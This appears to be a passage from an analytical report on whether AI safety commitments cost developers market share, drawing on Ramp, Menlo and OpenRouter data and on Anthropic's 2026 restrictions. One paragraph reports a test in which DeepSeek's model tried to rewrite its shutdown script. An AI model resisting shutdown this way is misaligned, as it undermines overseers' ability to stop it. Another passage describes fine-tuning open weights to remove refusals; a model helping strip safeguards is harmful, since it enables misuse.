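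American start-ups differ in whether they have published safety policies. Magic, a small developer of coding models, published one in 2024, and MLex (2025) reported the following February that it had joined the Seoul list. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both started by former OpenAI leaders, had no known frontier policy at the end of 2025. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which set out to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, could train a very large model and stay far below the revenue threshold for the main duties of California's SB 53. But it would take no market share until it started selling.

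### Promises that open weights make impossible

A closed lab runs its model on its own computers or a cloud partner's, so it can check every request, ban abusive customers, fix a faulty safeguard overnight and switch the model off. A lab that publishes the weights loses these powers over the copies that others download. It can remove the files from its website, but people who already have them can still share them.

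Downloaded model weights include some safeguards, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them. But a user can train the model further on examples of answers that comply with such requests until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building the model did, so users may be able to remove a safeguard within hours of release, even if it took months to develop.

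A model can lose safeguards even without such tampering. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Customers using DeepSeek's own service get those filters, but anyone running the weights elsewhere goes without them unless they add their own.

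An open-weight developer can still make serious promises about what it does before release. DeepSeek now has to test open-weight models without its service's safeguards. Meta's framework goes further by requiring the company to consider attackers who retrain the model, and to train the model on dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. These are fixed costs, and a bad result could delay or cancel a release. The release decision also matters more than for a closed lab, which can release a model cautiously and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

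A developer that releases open weights avoids the per-use cost of filtering on copies that other people run. Whoever hosts the model can pay for filters or leave them out, and a host competing on price has a reason to leave them out. In the three-firm model, only costs that grow with sales changed the firms' shares. An open-weight developer therefore avoids the type of cost most likely to shift market share, even when it has a safety policy and spends heavily on testing.

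### Do developers take on commitments as they grow?

xAI, Meta and DeepSeek all accepted more obligations over time, but growth alone does not explain when they did so. Meta had revenue of more than $130 billion in 2023 and published no frontier policy until 2025. Alibaba is also huge, while Magic wrote its policy as a small start-up.

The timing of xAI's revisions fits legal deadlines better. The company rewrote its framework the day before the California law took effect and again about a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the same pattern among five large American developers, which published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. It described these documents as having "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent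 audits or clear authority to stop a release.

No such deadline explains DeepSeek's policy. A more likely reason is how capable its models have become, because a developer has little need for rules about releasing frontier-level hacking ability until its models come close to having it. If so, Moonshot and Alibaba may adopt similar policies as their models improve, although three companies are too few to establish a general pattern.

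An entrant can still benefit from the delay before it publishes a safety policy. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 and published its policy almost two years later. In the meantime, it could compete for customers without the obligations in Anthropic's or OpenAI's frameworks. Its rivals now have the same freedom until they write their own policies.

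## Who has gained market share since the promises were made?

American businesses moved mainly towards Anthropic, which had published the first safety policy, while DeepSeek, xAI and others were selling models without a published one. Use of Chinese open-weight models grew enormously on OpenRouter, a service that sells software developers access to many labs' models, but most of the spending there still went to closed models. No single data series covers the whole market, and each leaves out buyers that another includes.

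### Which developers American businesses pay

The best monthly figures on business customers come from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for more than 85,000 American firms. Its AI Index counts a firm as a customer of Anthropic or another developer if the firm paid that developer anything that month.

By this measure, Anthropic had fewer than 1% of firms as customers in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). OpenAI was still far ahead in Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) and, three months later, in Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Anthropic then grew quickly and overtook OpenAI in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) dated the change to April, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, gave Anthropic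 a narrow lead in May. Both companies' figures rose by almost seven points between April and May, which looks more like a revision of the data than a sudden gain in customers. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Anthropic's lead was about four points by October.

| Share of firms on Ramp paying | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
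| July 2025 | 11.1% | 35.1% | 1.5% |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | – |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% | – |
| July 2026 | almost 44% | about 40% | – |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.1% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is the only entrant in the index with more than a sliver of the market. DeepSeek had 0.3% of firms in September and Mistral 0.2%. xAI's share first jumped in July 2025, from 0.6% to 1.5%, in the same month that it released Grok 4 without a safety report. But Anthropic and OpenAI each gained more points than xAI that month. Most of xAI's growth came later, after it had published its framework, and its largest reported gain came in October 2026, just after Musk signed the White House Accord.

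The percentages overlap because a firm can pay several developers. In October, 56.8% of firms paid for AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of the firms that paid for AI. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian puts the overlap at only 16% early in the year and 8% a year before that. Anthropic seems to have won many of its customers without OpenAI losing them.

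Ramp's index gives a firm with one cheap subscription the same weight as one with a huge bill, although the top 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp. The sample leans towards technology companies. Large enterprises often buy models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, or use a different expense system, so the index misses many of their purchases. It also captures little of the use of Google's AI, because it leaves out free tools such as Gemini and AI features inside other software, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

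Employees' personal chatbot accounts are missing too. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports a survey in which 36% of recent AI users had used AI for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot.

### Where businesses spend their money

Ramp also tracks spending on tokens at firms that use its tool for managing those bills. In the week to 23 October 2026, Anthropic received 60.5% of this spending, OpenAI 35.1%, xAI 2.2% and Google 1.9%.

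Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* reaches a similar ranking, but Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if the company looks successful. The report estimates enterprise spending on APIs, which companies use to send requests from their own software to a model. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Open models had 4% of spending, and their share of usage rose from 11% to 19%.

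Google may have lost share without losing sales. Menlo estimates that all enterprise spending on deploying AI grew from $33 billion to $177 billion. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's sales more than doubled.

Surveys of larger companies can show a different leader. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked organisations with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used to coordinate AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. This is weak evidence of who is winning, because respondents were self-selected and the leader changed repeatedly between monthly surveys. But the results differ over the order of the incumbents, and no developer without safety commitments comes near the top.

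### Tokens and downloads

Usage figures are much better for the entrants. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) counted six Chinese models among the top nine in mid-November, with 111 trillion tokens in total, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. A year earlier, only one Chinese model, from MiniMax, was in the top nine.

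Some companies that release open-weight models have also made safety commitments. Nvidia, which signed the Accord, made the open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of those three American models.

Use of closed models also grew, because total traffic on OpenRouter rose from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion. Closed models' share fell from 69% to 22%, but their traffic rose from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, a fifteenfold increase. The open models' gain therefore came mostly from new usage. Some of that usage might have gone to closed labs if no cheap alternative had existed, but much of it might never have happened at the closed labs' prices.

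Closed models, however, received nearly three quarters of the spending on OpenRouter for about a quarter of the tokens, so customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for them. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on coding, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Kimi's position suggests that open-weight models are no longer confined to cheap, simple work.

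Token counts exaggerate use by agents. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and an agent typically resends its earlier instructions and files to the model at every step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A developer whose models suit long automated jobs can therefore have a large token share with relatively few customers.

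OpenRouter also does not record what customers buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, or what they run on their own machines. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. OpenRouter averaged about 36 trillion a day in late November.

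Many American businesses have yet to try platforms that offer a choice of open and closed models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that only 3.6% of the firms on Ramp used one in August. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of the AI-buying firms on such platforms were also paying OpenAI or Anthropic in June. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all firms that paid for AI. They seem to be heavy users who add cheap models for particular tasks.

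Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers had about 17% of the site's downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because an automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a hosting company can download a large model once and serve it to a million people.

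### Consumers

The biggest consumer chatbots all belong to companies with many safety commitments. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and in September 2026 that the company had 1.2 billion in all. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Each company's audience grew by about half, though weekly and monthly counts are not comparable with each other.

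It is harder to tell whether Meta and xAI have gained market share. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. xAI counted about 600 million monthly users in January 2026, but that total combines users of its Grok chatbot with users of the social network X, so it is unclear how many people use Grok itself. Because all four companies signed the Accord, competition among them might show the effect of a stricter or looser policy, but it cannot show developers without commitments gaining market share.

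### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models can take customers from closed labs only if they are good enough, so the capability gap matters as well as the price. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

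These numbers depend on when they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Closed labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, are somewhat longer. It found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, found a larger gap in hacking and computer security. The leading open-weight model in that area was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

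The gap has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. So a closing gap does not explain the sudden growth of open-weight models on OpenRouter well. A better explanation is that open and closed models improved together until the open ones could do work people pay for. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

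### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Latest result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Firms paying each developer (Ramp) | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, xAI 6.3% | Size of the bill, free tools, many large enterprises |
| Enterprise API spending (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Subscriptions and free use |
| Spending on OpenRouter | Closed models, nearly three quarters | Direct sales and cloud contracts |
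| Tokens on OpenRouter | Open-weight models, 78% | Direct sales, cloud contracts and self-hosted models |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, to late 2025 | China slightly ahead of the United States | Whether anyone uses the model |

Suppose a company stops using OpenAI's API, downloads a DeepSeek model and runs a million requests a day on its own servers. OpenAI loses a large customer, but DeepSeek earns nothing. Ramp records a payment for servers, OpenRouter records no tokens, and Hugging Face records one download, so none of their data shows where the customer went. Even accurate spending figures can therefore make the incumbents' market position look more secure than it is.

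Competitive pressure might show up in prices even when it doesn't show up in market shares. In its summer report on Chinese models, Ramp took the absence of broad price cuts as a sign that the major American labs were not losing much business. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced cuts, and the average price firms paid them had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. In late October it was $0.56. In its September report, Ramp attributed the recent trends to the labs' own price cuts and to customers choosing their cheaper models, and found little sign that open or Chinese models were responsible. Those models may still have influenced the cuts, since a lab can lower its prices to keep customers.

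### Did safety promises cause any of this?

Anthropic went from almost no business customers to more than any rival while operating under one of the industry's most detailed safety policies. It is therefore hard to believe that safety promises drive away very many business customers, unless Anthropic had other advantages that outweighed the loss. It did have a popular coding product. Its rise doesn't show whether its promises drove some customers away or attracted some, or whether almost nobody considered them when choosing a model.

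Price explains far more of the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter than safety could, although their developers have promised less and their growth better fits the idea that safety commitments hand market share to entrants without them. If safety measures made up a fifth of what closed labs charge, which is a generous guess, removing them all would reduce an eightfold price difference to a little over sixfold. Much of the difference comes from the kind of model, since several of the most popular Chinese models are small, fast versions that would be cheap under almost any safety policy.

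Chips also affect market share. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives Chinese developers a reason to design efficient models and to publish weights that other companies can run on their own hardware. American labs can run short of chips too. When Anthropic first passed OpenAI, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned about frequent Claude outages. Market-share data don't distinguish customers who leave because of outages from those who leave because of a safety filter. Kharazian cites xAI's huge supply of computing power as a reason for its growth, along with its coding tool and a popular agent.

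OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, and several governments have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Ramp covers only American businesses, many of which may hesitate to send data to a Chinese company. More than half of OpenRouter's usage came from outside the United States, according to its 2025 report. Ramp and OpenRouter would therefore probably give different rankings even if every developer had made identical safety promises.

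Comparing developers in similar positions removes some of these differences. The leading Chinese labs face much the same chip controls and distrust abroad. Moonshot has promised the least on safety among them, yet DeepSeek, which had signed the Chinese industry pledge, had far more traffic on OpenRouter. This doesn't support the idea that fewer promises bring more customers, though the pledge required so little that it would hardly have affected DeepSeek's costs. Mistral had published no frontier safety policy by the end of 2025 either, and hardly any of the firms in Ramp's data are its customers.

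OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell from 44.2% to 35.1% between the week ending 25 September 2026 and the week ending 23 October, a period that included its halted rollout. Most of that drop probably came from lower prices. The average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42% over those four weeks, compared with 16% for Anthropic's, while OpenAI's share of the tokens themselves fell by only three percentage points. The halt might explain some of the rest of the drop, but so might a competitor's new product.

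A lab could measure how a safeguard affects sales by offering the same model at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of customers, with a filter for one group only, and comparing how much each group buys. Labs may run tests like this privately. The method would not work for a delayed release, which affects every customer at once, or for a promise whose value lies in the company's general reputation.

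Without an experiment, researchers could look for a lab that changed one commitment on a date unrelated to its product launches or price changes. They would measure how its sales changed afterward, then subtract the change in sales over the same period at a similar lab whose commitments stayed the same. If the two labs compete for the same buyers, this method exaggerates the effect, because a customer who switches from the first lab to the second lowers one lab's sales and raises the other's, and is therefore counted twice.

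Comparing different customers of the same lab avoids much of this problem. A filter on hacking requests should bother security researchers far more than people who write marketing copy. If both groups use the same model at the same price, a drop in use among the security researchers alone would be good evidence that the filter drove them away. The total market shares that Ramp, Menlo and OpenRouter publish don't separate these groups. Kitson reports that Kharazian linked Claude Fable 5's slow adoption to both its price and its data-storage rules, but market shares alone can't show how much each contributed.

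## What did customers do when a lab restricted its best models?

In 2026 Anthropic withheld one model from most customers, sold another on terms that many companies disliked, and refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for two purposes. Most of the lost business that can be traced went to OpenAI, which has made similar safety commitments. Anthropic's revenue rose steeply throughout. These episodes show the effect of particular safeguards better than total market shares do, although prices and products were also changing.

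### What safeguards cost to run

Among safety measures, classifiers that screen prompts and answers have the best-measured per-use overhead. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a version it considered practical added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run its model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one request in 260. In January 2026 the company reported a redesigned system that added only about 1% and refused 0.05% of traffic, or one request in 2,000. The redesign needed less computing power mainly because it checked everything with a lightweight method and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier.

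In the three-firm model, adding 23.7% to both incumbents' unit costs would raise the entrant's share from a third to about half, while adding 1% would hardly change it. The older system's real effect would have been smaller, because running AI models is only part of a lab's costs. Anthropic also removed most of the added cost in about a year while keeping the safeguard, which an airline with an expensive union contract could not do.

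Wrongful refusals may now cost a lab more than the computing does. They average one in 2,000 requests, but an agent may send hundreds to finish one job. If refusals were random, a job of 200 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one, compared with 53% under the older system. In practice, refusals cluster by subject, so a biologist or security researcher may see them every day and look for another supplier.

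The main drawback of testing before release is delay. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, people testing the company's newer models sometimes had only days. Shorter testing reduces the delay caused by a safety promise, but testers may miss more problems.

Anthropic recently accepted a longer delay, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment.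 These employees are some of the scarcest workers in the industry, so taking them off other projects probably costs Anthropic more than their salaries.

Every current Claude model remains on sale despite the delay. Any lost business will come later, when customers are waiting for a model that would have been ready without the delay, so 2026 sales figures can't show it.

### What Anthropic told investors

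Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, describes the commercial risks of the company's safety work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

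Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. This is probably the same delay that Amodei discussed publicly on 30 November.

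Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic also told investors its risk assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that before approving a launch, any AI company's board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. This would show which computing bills continue and what the company still owes its customers.

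By early November, Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If Anthropic delays a model, it can use some of the idle machines to serve existing customers, but it owes the money either way. A long delay could therefore be much more expensive for a lab that has booked its computing years ahead than for one that rents it as needed.

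Further restrictions may come soon. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Rijo explains that reaching it could trigger extra safety rules.

Risk warnings are weak evidence about actual losses. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong, partly because investors may sue over an omitted risk. Anthropic's list took up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down how much it would give up for safety, so as to sound like a normal business. He believed Anthropic did not intend to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too, though the six-week delay is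 a small exception.

Anthropic's public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, and EconoTimes reports that the shares opened 34% above their price of $83. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public-benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Some may still have done so, but nobody can observe what investors would have paid for Anthropic without its safety commitments.

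The filings also make it possible to compare Anthropic's sales with the dates of its restrictions. Rijo gives the company's revenue for the second and third quarters and for the first half of the year, so subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | Pentagon dispute comes to a head in February |
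| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Mythos Preview withheld from April; Fable 5 launched with restrictions on 9 June |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Fable 5's restrictions continue |

### Mythos: a model most customers could not buy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it judged the model too dangerous for general use. Mythos had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, as the newsletter article *AI, at a Crossroads* recounts. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did.

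Anthropic gave up some revenue even from these customers, because it offered participants up to $100 million of free use.

Most other customers waited about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It was in the same class as Mythos but had extra safeguards. Customers who wanted an unrestricted Mythos for hacking research still had to look elsewhere, but ordinary programmers and office workers could buy something close to it.

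During those two months, customers probably couldn't get the same hacking ability anywhere else. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. Anyone who wanted an ordinary coding model could still buy an older Claude or a competing model.

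OpenAI also restricted access to its cybersecurity model. A week after the Mythos announcement, it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security professionals it had vetted. This was a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests, so it may not have matched Mythos.

Open-weight developers came closer in the autumn. In October they were six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, which suggests that the best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of closed models from March or April. GLM-5.3 still may not have been able to do everything Mythos could. Not every Chinese developer sold its models without restrictions, either. MiniMax put limits on its M4 model.

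Anthropic's sales showed no sign of customers leaving. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it withheld Mythos, and in April it overtook OpenAI among the American firms in Ramp's data. It might have grown faster by selling Mythos immediately, but customers had little reason to leave over a product that no competitor offered. A lab would probably lose more business by restricting something its rivals already sell.

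Limited computing capacity is another reason why withholding Mythos may have lost Anthropic little business. Anthropic had frequent outages that spring, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its longer contracts. If it was also short of capacity in April, it could not have served all the extra customers that a public release of Mythos would have attracted. Restricting such a large model may even have freed capacity to sell its other models. A lab with spare capacity would have lost more business by withholding a similar model.

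### Fable 5: a model that many companies would not use

Fable 5 came with two safeguards that affected customers differently. One uses classifiers to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, some of these requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The restriction on distillation is only partly a safety measure, because it also protects Anthropic from competitors who would copy its work.

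A weaker answer is better for most customers than a refusal. But a security company might want Fable specifically for the work that the classifiers pass to Opus, and would then have little reason to pay for Fable.

Customers complained far more about data retention. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For Fable 5 and related models, however, Anthropic kept both for 30 days to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. Anthropic says it then deleted them automatically unless its safety systems had flagged the data or the law required keeping it. An attacker may divide an operation into many innocent-looking requests, which investigators can connect more easily with a record.

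The requirement came from Anthropic's own policy, not from a law. It changed nothing for consumers, whose plans already allowed Anthropic to keep data. Organisations that had arranged for zero retention, often because they handled confidential code, legal documents or financial information, lost that protection.

The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), even though Microsoft's cloud service was reselling it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its data retention rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

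The company then changed the retention policy in stages. On 20 August, Reuters reported a plan to let business customers hold the retained data on their own cloud servers. Customers would still have had to keep the data for 30 days (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*), so the plan would not have satisfied a law firm that wanted no copy at all.

By 2 September Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system meant to eventually give customers the privacy of zero data retention while preserving some protection against misuse (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Willing attributes the change to pressure from business customers and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data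 retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The original data retention policy had lasted about five and a half months.

It is harder to establish how many sales Anthropic lost as a result. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, blamed both price and data rules for Fable's slow start, but Kitson reports that he also linked OpenAI's growth to the appeal of its latest products to developers. Anthropic's share of firms stayed at about 44% from July to September, while OpenAI's rose by less than a percentage point. On this measure, Anthropic had stopped gaining customers but was not losing many.

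Revenue followed a similar pattern, with Anthropic's growth slowing in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The slowdown was more than the usual difficulty of growing quickly from a larger base, because the quarterly increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. If revenue had risen by $6.8 billion again, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.4 billion, or 8%, higher.

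The retention rule probably explains only part of that gap. Mowshowitz lists data retention among Fable's problems but adds that people disliked several of Anthropic's other models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that business may slow in summer. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price*, Anthropic used the September launch to address complaints about price as well as retention, so their effects are hard to separate.

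Anthropic's share of firms on Ramp rose by one percentage point in October, before the November announcement that customers could hold the data themselves. This timing weakly suggests that a better or cheaper model mattered more to those firms than data retention did. But some may have come back because Anthropic had promised to change the rule, and Ramp's data leave out many of the large organisations most likely to care about data retention.

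Anthropic could estimate the effect much better from its own records by comparing how quickly customers with and without zero-retention contracts adopted Fable. Both groups had the same model at the same list price, but only customers with those contracts lost any privacy. The company would have to allow for other differences between the groups, since a bank may adopt any new model more slowly than a software start-up.

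The most visible beneficiary was OpenAI, an established competitor with its own safety framework but better privacy terms. xAI was also growing, and by then it had accepted the same types of safety obligation. Neither company's gain is evidence that customers were leaving for developers without safety commitments.

Some customers could have switched without Ramp seeing it, by running an open-weight model on their own servers to keep their data in-house. Data retention is therefore the restriction most likely to send users to open-weight developers, including those that have made few safety commitments.

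### The Pentagon: a customer that retaliated

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over limits on how Claude could be used, not over a model Anthropic had withheld. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

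The contract was small for Anthropic. The company won it in 2025, and it was worth up to $200 million over two years. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue in little more than a day.

OpenAI quickly reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected the same two limits on surveillance and weapons, although the Pentagon could use the models for lawful purposes generally. OpenAI may have accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted, but the business still went to another incumbent, whose safety policy was one of the oldest in the industry.

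The designation was a bigger threat than the lost contract because it may also affect sales to private companies. It can make defence contractors wary of using Claude in government work, even if they had no dispute with Anthropic themselves. According to Nolan's article on the risk factors, the prospectus included a warning that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the dispute.

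Anthropic sued, and Nolan reports that a federal district court largely agreed with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. At the time of the October filing, the conflict had lasted about eight months.

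Some other customers responded favourably. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps soon after Trump's order, when the dispute was widely covered in the news. Downloading a free app is an easy way to express support, and some people were probably just curious, so the ranking is weak evidence that customers would pay more for products from a company that limits military use.

Business customers did not abandon Anthropic either. It gained customers among firms on Ramp that spring, and its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the order. The popularity of its coding product is enough to explain most of that growth. The same refusal, over two clauses in a usage policy, might have done far more damage to a company that was growing more slowly or selling mainly to governments. A defence start-up that depends on one department for half its income, for example, could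 hardly afford to lose that customer.

The episode also shows that a lab can lose more than the value of a contract by refusing it. An ordinary customer that dislikes a lab's terms buys from someone else, but a government can also discourage other customers, and the lab may spend years in court trying to stop it. Entrants might conclude that it is safer to have no published limits on military use, even if they wouldn't win any of Anthropic's business.

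### Do buyers pay for safety?

Companies buying AI say they worry about some kinds of safety. In a survey of 820 decision-makers described in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% named reliability and controlling hallucinations (false answers a model makes up) as their top challenge in adopting generative AI. Privacy and security concerned 53%.

These concerns are mostly about harm to the buyer. An AI system's mistakes can hurt a hospital and a data leak can hurt a bank, so both have reason to choose a more reliable or secure supplier. The labs' frontier policies deal mainly with other people's safety. If a filter stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon, the hospital benefits no more than anyone else, and it would benefit just as much if it bought its AI from a different company. Economists would expect buyers to pay too little for this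 kind of protection, even when the buyers approve of it.

Fable's retention rule put the two kinds of safety in conflict. Keeping prompts for 30 days may help Anthropic catch an attacker, but it also creates another copy of each customer's confidential material that someone could steal. Many of the customers who most wanted security therefore disliked the rule. In the three-firm model, they placed a negative value on the promise, which adds to its cost.

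Other safety work also makes a lab's products more attractive to customers. Many of the precautions that protect a lab's weights from theft may also protect its customers' data, and a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful. Buyers in regulated industries may want test reports to show their own auditors. Amodei's argument that AI companies can compete on safety and succeed commercially is strongest for this kind of work.

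Anthropic's customer figures somewhat support that view, but they don't prove it. At the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 who had spent over $10 million. Its net revenue retention, which usually compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, was about 900%, so on average their spending had risen about ninefold. These customers clearly tolerated the company's safety policies, but they may have been paying only for a good coding tool.

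Better evidence would come from the terms customers negotiate. Sharma advises companies buying AI to ask for notice when a supplier materially changes promised protections, a remedy if the change hurts them, and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. A customer who accepted a smaller discount in return for those rights would be paying extra for a safety promise it could enforce in court.

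## When a rule binds only some firms, do the others take the market?

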